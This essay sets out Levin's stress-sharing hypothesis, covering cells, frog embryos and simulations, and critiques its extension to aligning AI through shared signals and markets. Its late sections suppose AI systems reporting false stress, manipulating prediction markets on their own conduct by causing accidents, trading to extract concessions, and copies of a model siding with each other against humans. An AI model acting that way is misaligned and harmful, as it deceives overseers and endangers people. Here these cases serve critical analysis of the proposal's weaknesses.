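# Stress sharing among cells as a model for aligning collective agents

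## What cell stress means and how it could be shared

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, proposed stress sharing to explain how cells build and repair a body, a goal far larger than any one of them. He suggests that a stressed cell leaks chemical signs of its stress, which disturb the cells around it until the stress is gone. In 2024, he and Lakshwin Shreesha, who wrote the software, tested the idea in a computer simulation.

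Levin thinks the principle extends to other kinds of agent, and *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) applies the biology to artificial intelligence. The paper is about alignment, which means getting an agent or a group of agents to act according to the goals of those it should serve. It treats a healthy body as an example of alignment among cells and cancer as a failure of that alignment.

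### Setpoints, stress and the size of goals

A salamander that loses a leg regrows it, wherever the leg was cut, and growth stops when the leg is complete. A tail grafted onto a limb site slowly remodels into a limb. Levin's laboratory has made tadpoles with their eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places. The organs moved along abnormal paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back, and most of the animals became largely normal frogs.

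Morphogenesis is the process by which groups of cells build and repair the shape of a body. In *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, Shreesha and Levin (2024) treat it as error correction, like that of a thermostat. A thermostat has a setpoint, the state that a self-correcting system works to reach and keep. For the salamander's stump, the setpoint is a finished leg. Stress, in Levin's sense, is a signal of how far a system is from its setpoint. It is high after the amputation and falls as the leg nears completion. Stress in this sense need not be felt, and Shreesha and Levin leave open whether cells experience it.

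It is well established that tissues correct errors in their shape. Levin hypothesizes that they do this by detecting and reducing a quantity like stress, but the salamander example alone cannot confirm it.

A single cell has small setpoints, such as local acidity or food supply, while the setpoint for a leg has to belong to a group of cells. Levin describes this difference with the cognitive light cone, the size, in space and time, of the largest goal an agent can pursue. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives sugar as an example. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person can store sugar to bake a cake and can also work to stabilize world food prices over the coming century, beyond their own lifespan. The cone measures goals rather than perception, so seeing a distant star does not bring it inside the cone.

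Levin uses the term "cognitive glue" for any mechanism that binds competent parts into a larger unit with its own goals. Candidates include stress sharing, electrical links between cells, and competition for a limited pool of nutrients. Competition is a candidate because the level of the pool carries information about how much other cells have taken.

### The misplaced cell

Shreesha and Levin motivate the idea with a sheet of developing tissue in which one cell is in the wrong place. It belongs further up a gradient, a chemical concentration that varies across the tissue and so marks location. To get there, it has to pass neighbours that are already in the right place. Those neighbours detect no error in their own positions, so nothing prompts them to move, however far out of place the other cell is. The misplaced cell stays stuck, leaving a permanent defect in the tissue.

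Suppose the molecules carrying the stress signal can leak out and diffuse into neighbouring cells. Because all the cells of a body use the same molecules, a neighbour cannot distinguish a rise caused by another cell from one it produced itself. It responds as it would to its own error, by becoming readier to move. The misplaced cell can then pass between its neighbours and reach its correct position. Its stress falls, the leak stops and the neighbours settle again.

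Shreesha and Levin compare the effect to a rise in temperature during annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. In the standard version, a unit accepts a change that makes its state worse by an amount ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is the temperature. If, for illustration, stepping aside has ΔE = 1 for a neighbour, the chance that it does so is under 1% at T = 0.2 and about 37% at T = 1. Leaked stress would raise T around the misplaced cell, and T would drop once the cell had passed. The neighbours therefore don't need foresight, only a greater tendency to move at the right time and place.

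Each cell works to lower its own stress, and leaked stress molecules tie its stress level to that of its neighbor. A cell can therefore help a misplaced neighbor without caring about it, which Shreesha and Levin call "cooperation without built-in altruism". The argument has a gap, because a cell could lower the incoming signal without moving aside. It could break the molecule down, stop sensing it, or cut its links with the source. Stress sharing produces help only where helping is the easiest of these responses.

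The idea predates the simulation. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) set out a framework (TAME) for comparing agents of any material by the scale of the goals they pursue. In a boxed passage headed "Stress as the glue of agency", Levin proposes that the range of things that can stress an agent indicates how sophisticated it is. These stressors range from local glucose, through a limb that is too short, to inequality across the planet. The passage also includes an early version of the misplaced cell example, in which an organ buds in the wrong location and its neighbours make way because this reduces the stress signal reaching them.

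The scheme works because the signal loses its origin, so the receiving cell cannot tell another's stress from its own. This loss is called memory anonymization. In the TAME paper, Levin attributes it mainly to gap junctions, channels that join the interiors of neighbouring cells. When a cell secretes a molecule, receptors on the next cell's surface register it as coming from outside. But a burst of calcium that crosses a gap junction enters the neighbour directly, with no sign of where it began. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), Levin called this an "owner wiping property". The leaking molecules in the 2024 story reach the next cell from outside, so by Levin's own reasoning they should preserve some of the information that the scheme needs to erase.

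### A candidate molecule

If cells share stress by leaking stress molecules, those molecules should be found outside cells. Shreesha and Levin point to HSP90, a heat-shock protein that helps other proteins keep their working shape inside the cell and is also found outside it. Jay, Luo and Li (2022) review the evidence in *Extracellular Heat Shock Protein-90 (eHsp90)*. Normal cells release little or no HSP90 when they are not stressed. Under heat, lack of oxygen, radiation or injury, the amount outside the cells rises several-fold, and in wounded pig skin it rose by up to ten times.

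One form of the protein, Hsp90α, made human skin cells migrate when researchers added it in pure form to a medium without serum. The cells moved about 60% as much as they do in medium with 10% serum, and the protein had little effect on their growth. Stressed cells therefore release a protein that can make other cells move without multiplying, which is close to what the misplaced-cell story requires.

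Several facts count against reading more into it. The known triggers are physical and chemical insults, and nobody in this literature has shown that a healthy cell releases HSP90 because it is in the wrong place. Jay and colleagues regard it as an open question whether living cells actively secrete the protein or dead cells leak it, though they think the evidence favours secretion. Outside the cell, the protein does act partly through a surface receptor called LRP-1, so a receiving cell can at least respond to it as a signal from elsewhere. The most awkward finding is that mice lacking Hsp90α altogether look the same as normal mice, so mouse development can be coordinated without it. The sister form, Hsp90β, is essential to the mouse embryo, but it did not make skin cells move in the same kind of test.

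In 2024 Shreesha and Levin called the molecular mechanisms of stress sensing "largely unknown" and said they were building assays to follow how stress spreads through tissue. The 2025 and 2026 papers from Levin's centre that take up the idea are theoretical and report no results from those assays.

### Frog embryos in groups

Levin's laboratory has run experiments on groups of whole embryos rather than on the cells within one. In *Embryos assist morphogenesis of others through calcium and ATP signaling mechanisms* (2024), Tung, Sperry and colleagues exposed embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* to thioridazine, a drug that disturbs development, in groups of different sizes. They kept the volume of medium and the dose per embryo constant. No embryo survived alone or in a group of five. Survival averaged 13% in groups of 25, 44% in groups of 75, 85% in groups of 100 and 98% in groups of 300.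 Other kinds of harm produced the same pattern.

| Treatment | Outcome | Smallest groups | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Death | 100% (1 or 5 embryos) | 2% (300) |
| Forskolin, a drug | Excess pigment | 93.3% (25) | 13.9% (300) |
| Nicotine | Brain defects | 96.7% (10) | 10.1% (125) |
| RNA for a faulty ion channel | Defects, mainly of head and eyes | 100% (5) | 54.2% (100) |

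Tung and colleagues measured thioridazine in the medium and found no notable difference between group sizes, which suggests that the group effect isn't due to embryos absorbing or breaking down the drug. The ion-channel experiment is even stronger evidence, because the harm there came from RNA injected into each embryo rather than from a drug in the water.

The signal that passes between the embryos seems to be chemical and short-range. When the researchers put 300 embryos into separate solid-walled wells that shared medium only across the top, survival fell from 96% to 1.3%. Adding windows to the walls raised it to 63%. Blocking the embryos' view of one another made no significant difference. The leading candidate is ATP, which cells use as fuel and which also acts as a signal when it escapes from damaged tissue. Suramin, a drug that blocks the P2 receptors for ATP, raised the rate of defects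 in groups of 300 from 38.8% to 86.4%, close to the 96.2% rate in embryos treated alone. Suramin has other targets, but a second blocker also cut survival sharply.

The evidence for calcium is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Survival was 80.3% with a chemical that binds calcium and 86.7% without it, which is not a significant difference. In a separate test, pricking one embryo with a needle set off a wave of calcium activity that then appeared in an untouched neighbour, but the neighbour's activity peaked only 8% above its normal level. Tung and colleagues do not claim that such waves account for the protection.

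This work supports stress sharing by showing that harmed animals exchange signals and do better for it, but two of the results fit the misplaced-cell story badly. In that story, healthy cells are the ones that respond, but here untreated embryos gave no help. Misshapen heads appeared in 37.0% of treated embryos raised with untreated ones, 36.0% of those raised without them, and 23.3% of those in an equally large group in which every embryo had received the drug. A general-purpose stress signal should also work across kinds of harm, but embryos harmed by nicotine and embryos harmed by thioridazine did not significantly protect each other. Tung and colleagues infer that each kind of harm triggers its own repair information, which is nearly the opposite of an anonymous alarm. Neither result is final, because the embryos in these mixed groups met only after treatment and could not help each other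 while the drug was acting. Brain defects in the nicotine group also fell from 22% to 12.3%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

Work from another laboratory shows that healthy tissue can respond to a neighbour's damage. Joshi, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Supracellular contractility in Xenopus embryo epithelia regulated by extracellular ATP*, follow up their group's earlier finding that the spilled contents of wounded frog embryos make sheets of cells contract, even in unwounded embryos. They attribute control of this response to ATP outside the cells and one of its receptors, P2Y2. A brief contraction may help close a wound, but it does not loosen the tissue to let a misplaced cell through.

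The argument still lacks evidence that a wrong shape is itself a source of stress. Pavuluri (2022) proposed this in *Extraembryonic assistance and stress*, an undergraduate thesis that Levin supervised, and set out to look for stress markers in malformed embryos. The 2024 paper, which Pavuluri co-authored, reports survival, defects, gene activity, ATP and calcium, but does not settle whether a wrong shape causes stress.

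### Cancer, and stress that does not go away

If signals between cells hold a body together, cells that lose them should go back to looking after themselves. Levin explains cancer this way in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019). A cell cut off from the tissue's signals reverts to the goals of a single-celled organism, which are to multiply and to move wherever conditions are best. Its cognitive light cone shrinks from an organ to one cell, and it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

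Experiments on tadpoles give the account some support. Cancer-causing genes put cells into an abnormal electrical state and disconnected them from their neighbours. When Levin's group also added an ion channel that held the voltage in the normal range, tissue formed normally although the cancer gene was still strongly active. Disturbing the electrical connections could also make cells behave like spreading melanoma in animals with no genetic fault. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) adds that flatworms and salamanders resist cancer despite having large supplies of cells that can multiply and change type, which should make them prone to it if genetic damage were the only cause.

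*Nanotechnology and Cancer Bioelectricity*, a 2023 review from outside Levin's group, describes the findings on gap junctions in cancer as "contradictory". In one cancer cell line, a lack of gap junctions was associated with more invasion and spread, as Levin would predict. But tumour cells in the brain form gap junctions with astrocytes, the brain's support cells, and these connections help the cancer to spread, so a connected cell does not necessarily serve the body. The tadpole experiments manipulated voltage, so they are more direct evidence about electrical glue than about shared stress.

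Stress may even be what breaks the connection between cells. *Tumorigenesis as a trauma response* (Strasser, 2025) argues that shared stress built multicellular tissues, but that when a tissue cannot resolve stress, its cells weaken their links and look for local ways to relieve it. Strasser's examples include Barrett's esophagus, in which years of acid reflux turn the lining of the gullet into a type of cell that tolerates acid better. The change eases the local problem but raises the risk of one form of cancer by up to a hundred times. Strasser works at Levin's centre, and his paper is theoretical. Long irritation would also lead to cancer under more conventional accounts, so the example does not support his over the others. Still, his proposal fills the gap in the misplaced-cell story, because when no amount of moving aside quiets the stress signal, the only response left is to cut the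 link to its source.

HSP90 has the same two sides. According to the 2022 review *Hsp90*, tumour cells constantly release the protein, which helps them migrate and invade. Jay and colleagues report that injecting Hsp90α into the blood of mice strongly promoted tumour formation and spread to the lungs.

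## The computer simulation of stress sharing

The laboratory work does not establish whether misplaced cells leak stress. Shreesha and Levin used a computer model to study what would happen if cells did leak stress. They compared virtual embryos with and without stress sharing between cells.

A virtual embryo is a square grid of cells. Each cell is one of two types, 0 (black) or 1 (white). The target pattern is a smiling face, which Shreesha and Levin chose because it resembles the "electric face", a pattern of voltages that appears in frog embryos. Each embryo begins as a scrambled copy of the target, with the right number of cells of each type but many in the wrong places.

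### How the model works

The embryos evolve through a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly copies the best candidates with small random changes. An embryo's genome is its scrambled starting grid, together with a marker that sets how its cells develop. Every generation has three stages:

1. Development: cells move around the grid, up to a maximum number of swaps (4,725 on a 30×30 grid).
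2. Selection: the program scores each developed grid by its distance from the target and keeps the genomes of the best 10%. It keeps their starting grids, so an embryo does not pass on the improvements it made during development.
3. Mutation: the program refills the population with copies of those genomes, after swapping a few random pairs of cells in each copy.

Shreesha and Levin ran this cycle for 1,000 generations and repeated each experiment 10 times.

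During development, a cell is stressed if its type differs from the target's at that position, and fixed otherwise. Stress is either 0 or 1. A stressed cell gets all its information about where to go from the fixed cells. Each fixed cell checks the eight cells around it, and when it finds a stressed one, it broadcasts a "distress signal" that gives that cell's location and fades with distance. Only stressed cells of the opposite type to that cell respond, since one of them would be correct there. The program picks a stressed cell at random, finds the location whose distress signal reaches it most strongly, and moves it there along the shortest path by swapping it with the cells in between.

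When a fixed cell lies on that path, the moving cell stops if the embryo has no stress sharing. In an embryo with stress sharing, the moving cell passes its stress to the fixed cell, which opens a temporary tunnel. The moving cell goes through and the fixed cell stays where it is. In a hardwired embryo no cell moves, so only mutation and selection improve the pattern.

A row of four cells shows the difference that stress sharing makes. The target is 1000 and the row starts as 0001, so the first and last cells are stressed, and the two in the middle are fixed. The second cell detects the stressed 0 beside it and broadcasts a request for a 1 in the first position. The last cell, a stressed 1, tries to move left. Without sharing, the third cell blocks it. The first cell is blocked in the same way if it tries to move right, and the row stays at 0001. With sharing, both middle cells open tunnels,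 the last cell swaps places with the first, and the row becomes 1000. A hardwired row could reach 1000 only through a lucky mutation.

### Results

Stress sharing did clearly better on the two smaller grids. Fitness has a maximum of 1, for a perfect match. Shreesha and Levin rescaled it to spread out the high scores, so a fitness of 0.91 does not mean that 91% of the cells were right.

| Grid | Stress sharing | Hardwired | No sharing |
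|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | Reached the target by about generation 100 | At or near the target by generation 1,000 | Short of the target at generation 1,000 |
| 30×30 | Reached the target by about generation 400 | 0.975 at generation 1,000 and still rising | 0.91 at generation 1,000 and almost flat |
| 50×50 | Short of the target, and approaching the hardwired level at generation 1,000 | Short of the target at generation 1,000 | Short of the target and levelling off |

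The published account is inconsistent in places. For the 30×30 grid, Shreesha and Levin report that the sharing embryos succeeded at generation 400 in the captions, but at generation 500 in one passage of the text. For the 20×20 grid, the hardwired embryos reach the target at generation 1,000 according to the text but fall short according to the caption. Neither discrepancy changes which kind of embryo reached the target first.

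On the 30×30 grid, the advantage of sharing came late. For about 400 generations, the sharing embryos' genomes improved no faster than those of the hardwired embryos, whose cells could not move, even though the sharing embryos' cells were using nearly all the swaps they had. At generation 250, the sharing and non-sharing embryos had the same fitness, 0.88. The non-sharing embryos had improved quickly at first, but then they stalled and ended up doing worse than the hardwired ones. Their genomes had hardly improved, probably because small corrections during development made good and bad genomes look alike, so selection could do little to favor the better ones.

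The result on the 50×50 grid is weaker than the others. The sharing embryos matched the hardwired ones until about generation 400, fell behind, and were catching up when the run ended. Shreesha and Levin expect that a longer run would repeat the pattern of the smaller grids, but they lacked the computing resources to try one. So the claim that sharing helps more as the problem gets harder is still a prediction.

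In another experiment, the researchers left out evolution and followed single embryos through one lifetime, giving them a series of targets starting with the left eye and ending with the whole face. The sharing embryo completed every target, and its stress reached zero by step 40. The non-sharing embryo stopped developing after 10 steps, having gained about 1% in fitness between targets. It is odd that one embryo finished the face in a single lifetime when the main experiment took hundreds of generations. The limit on swaps may explain the difference.

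### What "sharing" does in the model

The published rules limit what the simulation can show in several ways that Shreesha and Levin do not spell out. The most basic is that the program marks each cell as stressed or fixed by comparing it with the finished face. Because the large goal is in the model from the start, the simulation cannot show small goals combining into a large one. Shreesha and Levin do say that they are studying how information about errors spreads, not how a tissue detects them, but the simulation still does not test Levin's claim that stress sharing is a cognitive glue.

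The neighbours also behave differently from those in the story of the misplaced cell, which become restless and move aside. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, Levin wrote that stress "causes other agents to work toward the same goal", but the fixed cells in the simulation do not do this. They neither move nor become readier to move, and they start blocking again as soon as the stressed cell has passed. Shreesha and Levin call the effect "a coercion of the fixed cell".

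The model also does not depend on a signal losing the information about where it came from. The distress signals that guide the cells carry an exact location and work only on cells of the right type. Embryos that do not share stress have these signals too, so both kinds of embryo communicate across the whole grid. Sharing only lets moving cells pass through fixed ones. The results would have been the same if the programmers had dropped the stress signal and allowed this directly.

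The simulation shows that cells sort themselves better when correctly placed cells do not block them. It does not show whether leaked stress would make neighbours move aside in a real tissue, where a neighbour has to give up its own place and might not get it back. Shreesha and Levin avoided this problem by forbidding swaps with fixed cells, which would have created new stress.

The limitations the paper lists mainly concern realism and scale. The grid is flat and cannot deform as cells move, there are only two cell types, and stress exists at one level instead of several, from molecules up to the whole organism. Evolving grids larger than 50×50 was impractical even on a machine with 256 processor cores. The rigid grid is probably the most important limitation, because a cell can tunnel through another without disturbing it only in a model of this kind.

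### Reach and goals

Shreesha and Levin also conclude that sharing enlarges the cognitive light cone. They measured a "radius of influence", the greatest distance at which a moving cell dislodges another. At the first step of development, this radius was 30 units with sharing and 5 without. It fell to zero by step 85 in the embryo with sharing and by step 10 in the embryo without sharing.

They report a similar contrast in how far cells travelled on the 30×30 grid. The average distance was about 2,500 units with sharing and 200 (in the text) or 250 (in the caption) without it. The 2,500 figure cannot be the distance between a cell's start and finish, because opposite corners of the grid are only about 41 units apart.

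Both measures describe how far a cell's effects extend, whereas the light cone measures goals. Lyons and colleagues, including Levin, write that the light cone is not "the scale of reach of an agent's sensors or effectors". In the four-cell row, the radius of influence is 0 without sharing and 3 with it, but the cells have the same setpoints in both cases. The last cell in the row sets off for the same place under either rule, and sharing affects only whether it arrives. The cell therefore pursues the same goal in both cases, so one can't discount its goal without sharing on the grounds that a blocked cell is unable to pursue it.

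The radius falls to zero as the pattern nears completion, even though the target remains the whole face throughout. This is another reason to doubt that the radius measures goals. Shreesha and Levin compare the decline to the shift from large rearrangements in an animal embryo to local maintenance in the adult, and suggest that changing the stress response might affect aging. A simpler explanation is that the radius shrinks because fewer cells are still out of place.

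### Can an observer work out the goal?

Shreesha and Levin tested whether an observer could work out an embryo's target from its stress, which measures the distance from that target. They used two stress-sharing embryos, one developing into the smiling face and the other into a thumbs-up sign. Maps of the stress gave partial visual hints of the targets early on, but these had disappeared by the halfway point.

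Shreesha and Levin also scored how similar each map was to its target, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (an exact match). For the thumbs-up sign, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.63 (0.61 in the caption). For the face, it fell from 0.48 (0.47 in the caption) to 0.25. Random maps scored about 0.5. They conclude that sharing stress keeps an observer from inferring the goal in a straightforward way, and they call this a primitive form of the privacy that makes brain activity hard to decode.

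Two patterns and one similarity score are weak support for such a general claim. The experiment also did not include an embryo without stress sharing for comparison, so it cannot show that sharing hid the goal. The observer was at a disadvantage too, because the maps showed stress but not cell types.

If the observer also knew the cell types in the four-cell row, it could work out the target exactly before any cell moved. The types are 0001 and the unshared stress is 1001, where a 1 marks a stressed cell. A stressed cell has the wrong type, and there are only two types, so switching the type of every stressed cell gives the target. This can be written as 0001 XOR 1001 = 1000, where XOR flips each digit of the first number that lines up with a 1 in the second. The same calculation works on a grid of any size, for any pattern made of two types.

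Sharing stress spoils the calculation. If both end cells have spread their stress to their neighbours, the stress map becomes 1111 and the calculation gives the wrong answer, 1110. Shared stress can therefore hide the target from an observer who has no other information. But an observer who can separate a cell's own stress from the stress it received can still recover the target, as can anyone who waits for the embryo to finish developing.

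### Cells that evolve their own use of stress

*The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier model from Levin's group that left more to evolution. Its virtual cells face the "French flag problem", in which a tissue that starts entirely blue has to form blue, white and red stripes. Every cell runs the same small neural network, which sets how much of each of several molecules the cell passes to its neighbours through gap junctions. One molecule determines the cell's colour. Another, the "stress molecule", has no built-in effect on colour, so evolution can find a use for it or ignore it. A cell can't tell where the molecules it receives came from.

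The cells need energy to survive, and how much they receive depends on how closely their whole stripe matches the target. No cell has direct information about its correct colour, which makes this a better test of how individual survival can serve a larger pattern. The target still comes from outside, though, through the energy reward. Each network also receives the difference between the size of its cell's group and the size of a finished stripe.

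Pio-Lopez and colleagues focused on one evolved tissue in which stress worked as a signal. The tissue matched 94.4% of the flag on average over 20 runs. Stress rose shortly before the cells changed colour and fell as the stripes formed. When the researchers held stress at zero, the match dropped to 67.3% and the cells of the red stripe died. The tissue could also repair itself, although evolution had not selected for repair. After the researchers turned two columns of the red stripe white, the cells restored them within 10 steps. When the whole red stripe turned white, the cells could not recover and died.

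However, of the 10 evolved tissues that solved the problem well, only this one needed stress, and three of the others did better on average when stress was blocked. Across all 10, the average match was 93% with stress and 91.5% without it.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues suggest that stress is more useful when conditions change. When they switched the target pattern partway through development, the one stress-dependent tissue scored 89.2% and the other nine averaged 73%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the test treated the stress-dependent tissue's score as a fixed number. The test shows that this tissue beat the average of the others, but one tissue is too few to show that stress was the reason.

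The model also led to an experiment on living animals. In long runs, the virtual tissue sometimes began to remodel itself well after the pattern had settled, with a burst of stress but no outside disturbance. Pio-Lopez and colleagues looked for something similar in flatworms that had regrown without heads after drug treatment. Biologists had assumed that this headless form was permanent. Of 181 worms, 22% began to change shape four weeks or more after being cut, and 61% of those regained a normal body with a single head.

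It is impressive that a simple model prompted the discovery, but the experiment supports late remodelling, not stress sharing, because the researchers did not measure stress in the worms. The simulation also matches the experiment only loosely, because the virtual tissue drifted away from a nearly correct pattern and returned to it, while the worms had kept an incorrect one for weeks.

### Units that respond together

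In *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment* (2024), Tissot, Levin and colleagues studied how a group could come to act as one agent. Each unit in their model has two possible actions and takes the one that minimizes its stress. They added positive feedback on the timing of the units' responses, loosely similar to how weakly linked pendulums fall into step. Groups of units suddenly began to respond to outside stress as single units had before, and they became measurably better at solving problems.

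A made-up example shows why timing can matter. Suppose two units each have a stress of 1 while they remain in an old state, and a unit in a different state from its partner has an extra stress of 2. If one unit changes alone, its stress rises from 1 to 2, so neither changes. If both change at the same moment, each unit's stress falls to zero.

This model addresses how a larger agent forms more directly than the smiling-face grid does, because the group becomes able to respond without anyone programming that ability at the group level. But it does not support the idea that leaked stress causes the larger agent to form, because the timing of the units' responses joins them together.

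## The argument from cells to aligned AI

None of these models includes people or AI systems. Levin and his co-authors extend stress sharing to both through a theoretical argument that they began before the simulation. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) defines care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and seek that relief. An agent starts by reducing its own stress. If the sensors that track its own state also begin to track the states of others, it starts to relieve their stress too, and its cognitive light cone grows. The paper's model for this is the Bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist commitment to seek awakening for the sake of all living beings, and it recommends the vow as a design principle for AI. A follow-up, *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023), treats technology as a partner of humans and not merely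 a tool.

A cell cannot discount stress that leaks from another cell, because it cannot distinguish that stress from its own. An AI agent that reads another's stress through a sensor can know whose stress it is, and can give it any weight, including none.

### Prices as shared stress

Lyons and colleagues look to economics for a case in which self-interested strangers coordinate. They think any such group faces two problems. Its members have no reason to accommodate one another (the incentive problem), and they would not know what others needed even if they wanted to help (the knowledge problem). Shared stress solves both, because a member that feels it learns that something is wrong and has a reason to act.

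Lyons and colleagues argue that prices work like the stress signals shared between cells. Someone whose bread has gone mouldy buys another loaf, which pushes the price up slightly. Other shoppers see the higher price and buy a little less, leaving more bread for the person who needs it. They don't know about the mould or feel the buyer's hunger, so the signal has lost its origin, as it does between cells. Lyons and Levin had already used the economy as a model of collective intelligence in *Cognitive Glues Are Shared Models of Relative Scarcities*. In the version published in 2026, Levin and Lyons argue that any cognitive glue must solve the same kind of problem as the price system, in broadly the same way.

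The analogy between stress sharing and markets fails for people without money. Lyons and colleagues write that under shared stress no member is content until all are, and they equate this with economic equilibrium. But a market is in equilibrium when supply matches demand at the going price, and a hungry person who cannot pay adds nothing to demand. In the story of the misplaced cell, the stress signal stops when the cell reaches its place, whereas a buyer stops bidding for bread either after getting it or after running out of money. They accept that prices sometimes fail to carry information that matters, and they suggest taxes and subsidies as repairs, but a market with accurate prices can still leave someone without bread.

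They want to copy the biology only in part. They reject any merging of people's memories or identities, and one advantage they see in prices is that people can use them to coordinate while remaining separate individuals.

### Misalignment as an externality

For Lyons and colleagues, alignment means that people have chosen what happens to them. In economics, an externality is an effect that one party imposes on another without agreement, so on this view removing misalignment means removing externalities. Lyons and colleagues argue that standard economics cannot define externalities because it assumes that people are rational.

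In their example, Alice's loud parties keep her neighbour Bob awake. Suppose the parties are worth $10 to Alice and the lost sleep costs Bob $20. Bob can pay her $15 to stop, which leaves each of them $5 better off. If the parties are worth $20 and the sleep $10, Bob does better to put up with the noise, and economic theory treats this as his choice. Either way, no externality remains. By the same reasoning, Bob "chooses" the orbit of Mars, since he accepts it as part of the best life he can afford.

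Lyons and colleagues respond by limiting what an agent can choose. They define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone. For example, someone may guard against many household poisons but have no way to detect carbon monoxide. This is a gap in their light cone, and a detector fills it. Insurance can likewise bring a storm inside the cone, although nobody can control the weather.

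This definition no longer requires a second party. An uninsured storm counts as an externality even though nobody caused it, which makes the concept a poor guide to misalignment between agents. The definition also changes what the light cone means. Doctor and colleagues (2022) allow an agent's light cone of care to include things too distant for the agent to affect, whereas Lyons and colleagues (2026) in practice exclude whatever the agent cannot regulate. If a person cares about a distant war but can do nothing to stop it, the war is inside the cone on the first account and outside it on the second.

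The paper also treats externalities as reciprocal, following the economist Ronald Coase. If someone stops Alice's parties for Bob's sake, Bob has harmed Alice. Lyons and colleagues infer that misalignment between people and AI can be attributed to either side, and that it is most useful to attribute it to the side where a change would bring the greatest improvement for the least sacrifice. This is sensible advice when a small change in human institutions would prevent a conflict. But it could also require people to give way to an AI because that takes less sacrifice than changing the AI, and the definition gives them no grounds to object.

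### Whether the AI's values matter

Lyons and colleagues conclude that alignment belongs to the whole system, and that it is "meaningless to say whether an individual agent is aligned in isolation". The task is then to make the effects of each agent's actions register with everyone affected, rather than to give each AI the right values. They regard this as mainly an engineering problem, not a philosophical one.

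The paper is right that institutions matter, since the same AI could be harmless under one set of rules and dangerous under another. But a signal only influences an agent that cares about it. Suppose an action does $30,000 of damage to a town, and the government taxes it by that amount. An AI that would gain $20,000 from the action won't take it. One that would gain $50,000 pays the tax and goes ahead, and one that is indifferent to money ignores the tax. The three receive the same signal and differ only in what they want. The paper's conclusion also depends on values, because it describes alignment as arising when AIs and humans have a common goal.

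Lyons and colleagues could answer that shared signals change what an agent wants. They argue that an agent that joins a group acquires a larger self, so that harming another member resembles harming oneself. However, *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* describes the light cone as having several dimensions that need not grow together, including range in space, depth in time and the set of beings an agent cares about. A honeybee, for example, navigates over long distances but may plan only a short way ahead. An AI could likewise gain reach and foresight without caring about anyone new. Even a larger self may also leave out those affected by its actions. A company and its AI systems could share every signal with one another and still pollute a neighboring town.

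Body cells mostly share a genome and usually die with the body, which gives them a further reason to cooperate that people and AIs may lack. The price analogy partly addresses this objection, because markets coordinate unrelated strangers. But those strangers depend on one another for food and income and live under laws against theft and fraud. An AI might need much less from people. Copies of one AI model share something like a genome, the numerical weights set by training, but that would give them a reason to side with one another rather than with humans.

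AIs can also be strategic about stress. Doctor and colleagues write that properly coupled cells cannot hide information from each other, and that a cell which injures its neighbour feels the effects within seconds. An AI and a person have no such link, so an AI could report stress it doesn't have, exaggerate what it has, or ignore the stress of others. More generally, *Collective Intelligence as a Public Good* notes that tension between individual and group interests may affect how much collective intelligence a group can achieve.

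Prices offer some protection against exaggeration because bids cost money. Someone who pays $8 for a loaf worth $4 to them loses $4. This protection is weaker against a rich agent, and it fails when the false bid earns the agent more elsewhere than it loses on the purchase.

### The alignment compiler

The paper's practical proposal is an "alignment compiler". It is named after the anatomical compiler, a tool Levin hopes will one day translate a desired body shape into the signals that make cells build it. The alignment compiler would do the same for a society of people and AIs, using markets as the signals.

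Lyons and colleagues model it on a proposal for central banks. Suppose a bank wants nominal GDP, the total value of a country's output at current prices, to grow by 5% a year. It could offer a futures contract, a bet on the growth rate, instead of trying to build a detailed model of the economy. The contract might pay its buyer $100 for each percentage point of growth above 5% and cost the buyer $100 for each point below. A trader who expects 7% growth buys, hoping to make $200. Each purchase makes the bank tighten its policy, which lowers expected growth. A trader who expects 4% takes the other side of the bet, which makes the bank loosen its policy. Trading settles when traders expect 5% growth, so the bank finds the right policy without having to work it out.

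With the alignment compiler, AIs would answer a similar question: what would people have to do for the AIs to behave as people want? Lyons and colleagues argue that an AI with money at stake would reveal what it believes instead of deceiving or making things up. Trades could also automatically trigger changes in human behaviour, as they do in the bank's policy.

The paper does not specify what the contracts would pay out on. Statisticians publish official figures for national income, but no comparable figure exists for alignment. Someone would have to decide which outcomes count and how to measure them, which is much of the philosophical problem the paper was meant to avoid.

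The bigger weakness is that a bet rewards honesty only if the trader cannot profit by changing the outcome. Almost nobody can move a country's national income alone, but an AI controls its own behaviour. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a certain AI causes no serious accident this year, and trades at $95. If the AI buys 1,000 contracts and behaves well, it makes $5,000. If it sells 1,000 and then causes an accident, it makes $95,000. If trades trigger automatic responses, the AI could also trade just to win concessions from people.

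Levin's later work on markets suggests a defence, since other traders can profit by correcting a misleading price. But if they expected sabotage, they would sell too, and the price would fall. The market would then accurately forecast an accident that it had given the AI a reason to cause. Banning AIs from betting on their own conduct would remove that incentive but also exclude the traders who know most about that conduct. The compiler looks more useful for questions whose answers AIs can predict but not control.

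### The virtual governor

If alignment is a property of the system, the question remains what the system is aligned to. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026), which followed in July, argues that groups without a central controller align to a virtual governor, a goal that the group acts as if it were pursuing. The signals between members carry this goal, and no single member holds it. Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to build AI inspired by biology, helped fund the work.

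The term comes from electrical power grids, where the frequency of the current acts as a shared stress signal. The frequency rises when generators produce more power than customers use and falls when they produce too little. Each generator senses the frequency and adjusts its own output. Together they keep supply and demand in balance, even though none of them has data on the total demand or on what the others are doing.

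The power grid is a good example of coordination without a central controller, but a poor example of alignment without designed goals. Engineers choose the target frequency, usually 50 or 60 hertz, and build generators to respond to departures from it. The grid serves its customers because people gave it a suitable goal and designed its parts to meet it.

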